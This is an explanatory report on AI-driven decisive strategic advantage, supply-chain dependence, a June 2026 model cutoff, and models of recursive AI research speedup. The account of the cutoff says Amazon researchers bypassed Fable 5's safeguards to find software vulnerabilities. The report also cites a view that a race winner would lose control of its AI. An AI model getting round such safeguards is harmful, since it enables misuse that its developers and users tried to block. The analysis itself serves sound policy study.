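# Decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI, and whether it pushes other states toward asymmetric weapons

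## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and how does the argument run?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Since 2024 the idea has entered debates about national strategy, mostly about the United States and China. Some strategists now hold that the first state or small coalition to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain a lead that no rival could overcome.

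Most states cannot build such AI. If the strategists are right, or if other governments merely believe them, the states left out have a reason to look for cheap weapons that could still hurt the leader. Whether they would do so, and whether it would protect them, depends on a chain of claims about technology and about how governments behave when they are afraid. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

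### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Its military importance would lie mainly in research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, which makes it different from a single new weapon.

In Bostrom's sense, a project to build AI, possibly quite a small one, would have a decisive strategic advantage if it held "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition from Bostrom's book in a piece for the research group Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard changes over time, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also points out that domination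 can be much harder than destruction. Asymmetric weapons appeal to weaker states because of this difference, since a state may be able to destroy a great deal without being able to dominate anyone.

Bostrom distinguished the advantage from what its holder might do with it. One possible result is what he calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and solve every major problem of global coordination. It might be a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or even a body of global rules with effective enforcement. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter, separates the question of whether a project would gain the advantage from the question of whether it would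 then use it to form a singleton. Bostrom thought a superintelligence with the advantage would be more likely to form one than a human group would. A leading state could therefore, in principle, hold the advantage and leave everyone else alone, but other states would have to guess whether it would.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, who defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's "preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. Because this definition adds permanence, a five-year lead would not qualify. A state that expected a rival's lead to end would need protection only until then.

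Patell and Guest also apply the term to states, which could gain such an advantage more easily than a team could. In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. A large state could make do with a much smaller jump because it already has an army and a sizeable share of the world's output.

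A decisive military advantage is narrower than a decisive strategic advantage, because it doesn't cover economic or political control, or how long the advantage lasts. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the phrase for the military superiority that superintelligence might give its first developer over states without it. They require the leap in military capability to be extremely rapid, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

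Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue opponents without disabling anyone's nuclear deterrent. A state with a strategic monopoly has also upended the nuclear balance and can decide the fate of every rival. The difference matters enormously to China or Russia, but hardly at all to a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, because no deterrent protects it in either case. Much of the debate is about whether AI could defeat nuclear forces, but these states could be in serious trouble even if it could not.

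The deterrent in question is a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear policy turned towards secure retaliation as the early American lead over the Soviet Union narrowed, and from the early 1960s towards mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in turn. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

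A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

An asymmetric weapon lets a weaker state inflict great harm on a stronger one without matching its forces. Even if the weapon cannot win a war, its owner wants it to convince the stronger state that coercion would bring more harm than benefit.

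Under these definitions, a leader that could be reliably deterred by an asymmetric weapon would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because it could not impose its will on everyone. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that if deterrence still works after superintelligence arrives, the leader's military advantage was never decisive. The argument is therefore best read as a claim that other states arm themselves because the leader's advantage would be decisive if they did nothing.

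### The six steps

1. A state or a small coalition leads in AI. Companies build today's leading systems, but Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because governments can buy the capabilities and may draw closer to the companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would like the leader to be a coalition of democracies.

2. The lead grows and lasts. The proposed mechanism is AI that does AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the state with the better systems also improves them faster, and a small gap widens.

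3. The lead becomes military dominance. Systems that speed up AI research could speed up weapons research as well. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that military progress has so far been slow enough for rivals to secure their retaliatory forces in time, and that a state with superintelligence might leap years or decades ahead before they could respond.

4. Other states cannot build an AI supply chain in time. The supply chain is everything a state needs to build leading AI: chip tools, chips, memory, data centres, power, researchers and models. A state that controls too little of it depends on others for access. It might manage to build its own eventually, but by then the leader's position could be secure.

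5. These states cannot trust the leader's restraint, meaning a policy of showing that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival. A promise made today would have to bind a government that is far stronger and perhaps under different leaders.

6. Asymmetric weapons look like the cheapest insurance. A state that cannot catch up and cannot rely on promises may still be able to afford the means of doing serious harm.

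Amadori and colleagues call the view behind the first three steps the "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states it most plainly. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thinks a lead of only months could be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they do not predict that a state will reach that position, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could make a disarming nuclear strike possible.

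Most of the doubts concern the third step. According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that technical conditions make the advantage unlikely even for a state that alone possessed powerful AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection edited by Jim Mitre, Joel Predd and colleagues, includes debate over whether advanced AI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capability to more actors. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote on the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence remains a key check on even the most technologically powerful states.

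A weaker doubt about the second step concerns the size of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors who have only today's systems, but say it might give none over competitors who are slightly behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise rejects the idea that one state wins by crossing a finish line a week before another.

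Mateusz distinguishes two theses. The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical thesis is that the United States can get it under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Accepting the first while doubting the second seems the most defensible starting point, since nobody has built the technology and both sides are extrapolating. Mateusz also warns against treating a large lead as a decisive one. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to secure the political outcomes it wanted.

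The last three steps have less support in the literature. Katzke and Futerman mainly consider China and Russia, both nuclear powers, and the response that they and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss most is an attack on the leader's AI projects. It is a further inference to apply the same reasoning to states without an AI supply chain, and to arming against the leader rather than attacking it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, come close when they suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for the automation, which shows that a state might build such a system but gives little indication of how many would.

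### The advantage and the fear of it

The first three steps are claims about what AI can do, and the last two are about what governments expect. Governments may act on expectations that turn out to be wrong, because they must decide whether to arm years before anyone knows how capable AI will become.

Patell and Guest give a simple model of this. A rival can fight now, at a cost *c*, or wait. If it waits and the leader later uses its advantage against it, the rival suffers a larger loss *V*. Suppose that a leader who is restrained today has a probability *p* of having turned aggressive by the time it holds the advantage. Waiting then has an expected cost of *pV*, and the rival prefers to fight when

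*p* > *c*/*V*.

Their model assumes that the advantage will arrive. In practice, they acknowledge, a rival may doubt that it is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. *p* can include all three doubts. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss would be ten times as bad as a war, which puts the threshold at 10%, and that the rival gives each of the three claims an even chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The combined probability is then 12.5%. Because this is above the threshold, the rival would fight, even though it thinks the advantage will probably never be used against it and may well be impossible.

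War with a nuclear superpower could of course cost almost as much as defeat. In that case *c* is close to *V*, and the rival would have to be nearly certain before it attacked. A weapon kept in reserve changes the calculation because it costs far less than a war. If it costs *k* and would avert a share *d* of the loss, it is worth having when

*pdV* > *k*.

If *k* is low enough, even a small *p* is enough to make the weapon worth acquiring. In this sense the sixth step treats the weapon as insurance, which people buy for houses they do not expect to burn down. The argument is weakest at *d*, because a weapon that would not deter the leader averts nothing. The value of *k* must also include the risk that acquiring the weapon provokes an attack.

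Fear of this kind can also grow without any new capability. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" for democracies and an "eternal 1991", and Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power after its AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike might leave states quick to launch in a nuclear crisis.

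None of this establishes that governments already hold the belief. The AlphaGo research covers what military researchers wrote, not what leaders decided. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Patell and Guest note that scholars differ widely on how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues, in a 2025 article, at the low end.

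Katzke and Futerman point out that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do would have no motive to race for it. Such a state would also have no motive to arm against it, so a real but unforeseen advantage would never set off the last two steps of the argument. A sound proof that the advantage is impossible would remove the danger only if frightened governments believed it. Until then, they could keep acquiring weapons against a nonexistent threat, and the weapons would be just as dangerous.

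## Which states have an AI supply chain, and which depend on others?

The claim that most states cannot build an AI supply chain in time is better supported than the other steps of the argument. Only the United States and China are strong in most layers of the chain, and neither controls all of it. Every other state relies on foreign suppliers for something it could not replace within a few years. It is harder to judge how much this dependence matters, because a state may be able to use capable AI that it could not have built.

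### The layers of the chain

American companies design most of the chips that train and run leading AI systems. Nvidia and AMD are the best known, and both outsource manufacturing. Most of the software for laying out the chips is also American.

The next layer is lithography, which prints the circuits onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies almost all of the world's lithography machines, according to Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a supply chain survey for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (OIIP). ASML's position rests on decades of research and would be extremely difficult to copy. Its machines also contain critical American components, so the US government can press the Netherlands to refuse export licences for China. Chinese manufacturers have responded by combining several older machines, which costs more and works less reliably. A team of former ASML engineers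 has also reverse-engineered the company's most advanced type of machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, but as of June 2026 it was unclear whether their version fully worked.

Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing. Späth estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea makes most of the rest. His figure comes from sources published in 2021 and 2024, so the share may be somewhat different now. The US government has offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion to build factories in Arizona, but the most advanced production remains in Taiwan. Taiwan has a strong reason to keep it there, because the world's dependence on those factories makes a Chinese takeover more harmful to everyone, including China.

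AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China's chokepoint is its refining of rare earths, a group of minerals used in semiconductors and other electronics. It has about 90% of the world's refining capacity, and even ore mined elsewhere mostly passes through Chinese plants.

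The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Späth. China has 15% and the European Union about 5%. The research firm Epoch AI similarly estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% (cited in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

Operators usually measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Forecasters expect China's AI data centres to grow from 10.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 28.9 in 2030. The target for Stargate alone, a $500 billion project of American technology companies and a United Arab Emirates investment fund, is 10 gigawatts by 2028. The Emirates also plan a 5-gigawatt campus, and Saudi Arabia wants 1.8 gigawatts by 2030. The European Union hopes to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven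 years, but Nolan reports that energy costs, a shortage of capital and regulation have slowed construction there.

Späth counts only one leading AI model from outside the United States and China, and it belongs to the French company Mistral. Even that count may be too high, because Nolan describes Mistral's models as lagging behind American ones.

Researchers are the scarcest input in the AI supply chain. By some estimates, fewer than 1,000 people worldwide can build and advance leading models, and most of them work for a few companies, mainly American ones. Training one takes roughly a decade. AI researchers overall appear to be spread more evenly, with the United States ahead, China perhaps level with it, and India and Europe not far behind. But American companies pay so much more that many researchers trained in Europe leave.

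### What a full chain would cost

Späth concludes that no state other than the United States and China could realistically secure every layer of the AI supply chain, however much it spent.

Japan has committed over $16 billion of public money to Rapidus, which hopes to mass-produce advanced chips by around 2027. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have added one layer of the supply chain, but the company will still depend on ASML's lithography machines. Data centres cost more, with Stargate's budget working out at $50 billion per gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's plan comes to only $10 billion per gigawatt, probably because that figure leaves out most of the chips. At Stargate's rate, a state that wanted one advanced chipmaker and one gigawatt of computing would need at least $66 billion, and it would still have no lithography, memory or leading model of its own.

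The European Union's plans come closer to the scale needed for a full supply chain. In June 2026 the European Commission published a package that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in semiconductors, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Europe starts with ASML, which no other newcomer would have, but Späth still expects Europe to depend on American cloud companies in the near term.

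A full chain would therefore probably cost a newcomer well over $500 billion and take more than a decade, though this is a rough guess. Time may be a harder limit than money, because money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, and China has not yet replaced ASML despite far greater resources than any middle power. Whether a decade is too long depends on how soon the leader would gain a decisive advantage. If that took twenty years, a rich state or a group of them might catch up first.

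### The leader as a coalition

The United States could not keep its lead alone either, because its companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and minerals from Chinese refineries. Unless China overtakes it, the likely leader is a coalition of the United States and the countries that hold these chokepoints.

Several governments would have to go along with any abuse of a decisive strategic advantage, and some might object, which should in principle make abuse harder. But these governments are very unequal in power. Späth describes how the US government has extended its export rules to foreign products with no obvious American content. In May 2026 American lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow US export controls on advanced chip making. The Netherlands could object to an American decision, but it depends on the United States for security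 and components, so refusing to cooperate would do it serious harm.

Part of the coalition already belongs to a formal alliance, Pax Silica, which the United States leads to secure semiconductor supply chains. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. The alliance explicitly aims to counter Chinese AI development.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed the best-known plan for a broader coalition. An "entente" of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme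 that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even adversaries would eventually prefer the offer to continued competition. In a 2026 essay, according to The Decoder, he again called for democracies to share supply chains and deny adversaries access.

The offer is valuable to outsiders, most of whom could never afford their own AI supply chain. But they would receive the benefits of AI without the means of producing it, so the coalition could withdraw those benefits later. Autocratic governments have another reason to refuse. In return, they would have to support a strategy of promoting democracy, which may threaten their own hold on power, and North Korea is very unlikely to agree to that.

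Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. Existing arrangements don't follow that division, since the largest American-linked AI campus outside the United States is under construction in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente as harmful even to American security, because he expects whoever wins a race to human-level AI to lose control of it.

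### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 foreign governments learned how quickly they could lose access to American AI. Anthropic had recently extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and two colleagues recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). On 9 June the company released a new version, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners to use in defending computer systems, and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

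Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

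The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it adds that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were very strong.

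Americans regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Winter-Levy and his colleagues report that the government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly.

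European politicians were alarmed. According to The Next Web (2026), the European Union had to seek access from the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Decoder reported that some researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

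The episode is good evidence that the US government can take leading AI away from its allies within hours. It also weakens the idea that private ownership keeps this power from the government. Companies held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, but one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to cut off access. The episode is much weaker evidence that the United States would use AI to coerce other states, because the US government demanded nothing from foreign governments, its own citizens also lost access, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A cautious government could reasonably decide not to depend on the newest American models for anything vital, but it would need other evidence to conclude that it was in danger.

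### Where states stand

A place in the supply chain and a nuclear arsenal protect a state in different ways, and few states have both. The table sorts thirteen states by these two features.

| Group | State | Main contribution to the AI supply chain | Own nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States | Chip design, data centres, models, researchers | Yes |
| Leaders | China | Models, data centres, researchers, refined rare earths | Yes |
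| Chokepoint without nuclear weapons | Netherlands | Lithography machines | No |
| Chokepoint without nuclear weapons | Taiwan | Advanced chips | No |
| Chokepoint without nuclear weapons | South Korea | Memory, some advanced chips | No |
| Partial supplier | Japan | Chip tools and materials, a new chipmaker | No |
| Partial supplier | France | One leading model company | Yes |
| Partial supplier | India | Researchers | Yes |
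| Nuclear weapons, little AI supply | Russia | Little | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, little AI supply | Pakistan | Little | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, little AI supply | North Korea | Little | Yes |
| Neither | Indonesia | Little | No |
| Neither | Nigeria | Little | No |

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have something the leader needs, which gives them leverage even though they cannot threaten nuclear retaliation. The Netherlands and South Korea also have American security guarantees. Taiwan has no formal guarantee, so its factories are an important part of its protection. All three are more likely to join an American-led coalition than to face one.

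Russia, Pakistan and North Korea cannot bargain with AI supplies, but they can deter an attack for as long as their nuclear forces remain secure. Most states, including Indonesia and Nigeria, have neither form of protection. That alone doesn't give them a reason to arm, because most have no quarrel with the United States or China that would make an attack likely.

### Whether outsiders need the whole chain

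Späth does not think states outside the chain are in a desperate position. In his view, the United States and China are competing for global dominance, and coming second would be a serious loss for either. He sees other states as being in a separate, more forgiving contest, in which they need AI that is good enough for their own purposes and reasonable terms from the suppliers they depend on.

States that have no leading AI model of their own can use open models, which anyone can download and run. Späth reports that open models catch up with the leading closed models within three to six months, and he considers the remaining gap negligible for most things a state would want to do. Developers can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Späth concludes that states without a leading model can already obtain AI for military targeting,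 logistics, autonomous systems and economic automation.

Ukraine is his best example. It has no leading AI company and makes no advanced chips, yet more than 200 companies there help produce AI-guided drones, and in April 2026 its army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines. Ukraine also relies on software from the American company Palantir to combine its battlefield intelligence. Its success shows that a state can fight effectively with AI while depending on foreign suppliers, but not that it would be safe if those suppliers turned against it.

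Downloaded models offer some protection against a repeat of June 2026, because a foreign government cannot switch them off. Their users still need chips and data centres to run them, and Späth expects access to computing power to matter more as models take on more complex work. He also warns that open models might stop catching up if leading companies found a way to prevent distillation. States that had planned around open models would then be left with models that lag behind the leading ones.

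Späth's conclusion is also hard to apply to decisive strategic advantage, because he asks whether a state's AI can do the jobs its government needs done now. A state that feared the leader would need AI that could hold up against the leader's, and a model that guides drones well today might not help against superintelligence. His reassurance therefore holds only while the gap between the leading models and the open ones stays small.

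## Could a lead in AI grow and last?

The second step of the argument is that a small lead in AI would grow once AI systems did most AI research. Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how much of the research still needs people and chips. Even if the lead grew, it might not last, because rivals can copy much of what the leader has done.

### How the feedback loop works

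Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a law of growth that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. In their version *A* is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs. If a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. *R* is research effort, which includes people, AI systems and the chips they use for experiments. Software then improves at the speed

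*dA*/*dt* = *k* · *A*^(1−*β*) · *R*^*λ*,

where *k* is a constant. *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is probably below 1, because ten times as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as software gets better, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*k* · *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

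If *R* stays the same while *A* rises, growth slows. AI companies have avoided this so far by adding people and chips every year.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *cA*, where *c* is another constant, turns the growth rate into

*k* · *c*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

Growth speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. If they are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate, and if *λ* is smaller, progress continues but slows. If *λ* is only slightly greater, growth speeds up slowly. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, *A* has to double ten times for the growth rate to double.

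Automating AI research is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not if ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research. When software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, and both can be estimated from past data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1, the borderline. But the estimates of software progress they review differ widely. One is 2.5 times a year for pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and another is 10 times a year for the whole process. If research effort triples each year,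 those figures give returns of about 0.8 and 2.1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, thought the evidence suggested that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. It may, but the data are too poor to show whether the true return is above or below 1.

### The limit that computing power sets

The assumption that research effort grows in step with software is generous, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The research group Forethought accounts for this in one model by holding computing power fixed and letting only the AI's own labour grow.

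Suppose, for example, that labour and experiments contribute equally to research effort, and that the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. *R* then grows only with the square root of *A*, and growth speeds up only if *λ* is more than twice *β*, so a return of 1 would fall well short. If labour could not replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers would soon add nothing. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

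The size of training runs also limits progress, because some better algorithms only help in very large ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, progress stops once computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Past improvements in algorithms have helped large runs more than small ones. The researchers add that this may be because developers looked for algorithms that suited their growing supply of chips, and that developers might find other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

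These limits slow the leader down, but they don't necessarily help anyone else catch up. A state with fewer chips would meet them sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. With a return to research of 1, they calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on reports from Anthropic staff that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

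Different estimates could change this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that staff probably overstated their gains. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But if the return to research were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed public measure of how much of AI research is already done by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not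 fully autonomous in any of it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, used Claude to study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. Even if Claude graded them correctly, the 26% figure is a share of tasks, not a measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

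Anthropic also found that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, each researcher's total output had more than doubled.

AI agents have done less well where people have already made the easy improvements. The Decoder describes a METR test on a public project that has made training a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models the highly optimised March 2026 version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people. If that remains true, AI's boost to research will fade as the easy gains run out.

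For most of the year, Anthropic's position was that its pace had not doubled. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2x plausible.

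The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They put the possible range at 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

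There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that judgement.

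METR's result is compatible with the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR. A tool that makes researchers twice as productive raises the pace of progress once. Without more people or chips, the pace keeps rising only if each improvement makes the next one come proportionally faster, and a single doubling cannot show whether this happens. Still, the doubling came sooner than many people expected. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave only a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress, by a related measure, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

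The second step of the argument has better support than it had a year ago, but the new evidence comes from one company and covers one kind of task. AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially, but nobody knows whether this speedup will lead to further speedups.

### From months to multiples

Faster progress makes a given delay more costly. Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and that a follower reaches each level *L* months later. The leader's capability is then

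2^(*L*/*d*)

times the follower's. A follower four months behind faces a ratio of 2 if capability doubles every four months. If it doubles every month, the same delay means a ratio of 16.

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The formula assumes that the lag stays the same. A follower with fewer chips might fall further behind as research came to depend more on AI, while one that copied the leader well might catch up. The ratio also shrinks if the leader slows down. If the leader reached a ceiling, a follower on the same path would reach it *L* months later and the gap would close. The leader could make its advantage permanent only by using it while it was still large.

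"Capability" in the formula has to be something that can double. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. On this measure, a ratio of 2 means that the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long, not that the leader's economy is twice as large or its army twice as strong.

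The size of the ratio also depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on the capabilities index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use, an 8-point lead is equivalent to using about 3.4 times as much computing power in training. For mathematical convenience, they also define capability as the exponential of the score, which makes the same gap a factor of about 3,000, but none of these numbers measures power over other states.

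Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI could rapidly improve at designing better algorithms and at other easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, without becoming much better at the messier tasks that economies depend on. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it could spill over into other fields. A leader might therefore be hundreds of times ahead on the measure that drives the feedback loop but only modestly ahead in the capabilities that would let it coerce others.

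### Can followers keep up?

Open-weight models have so far stayed within months of the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, which roughly agrees with Späth's range of three to six months. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. That figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the general lag is growing, but cyber capability is closer to what a frightened government would care about.

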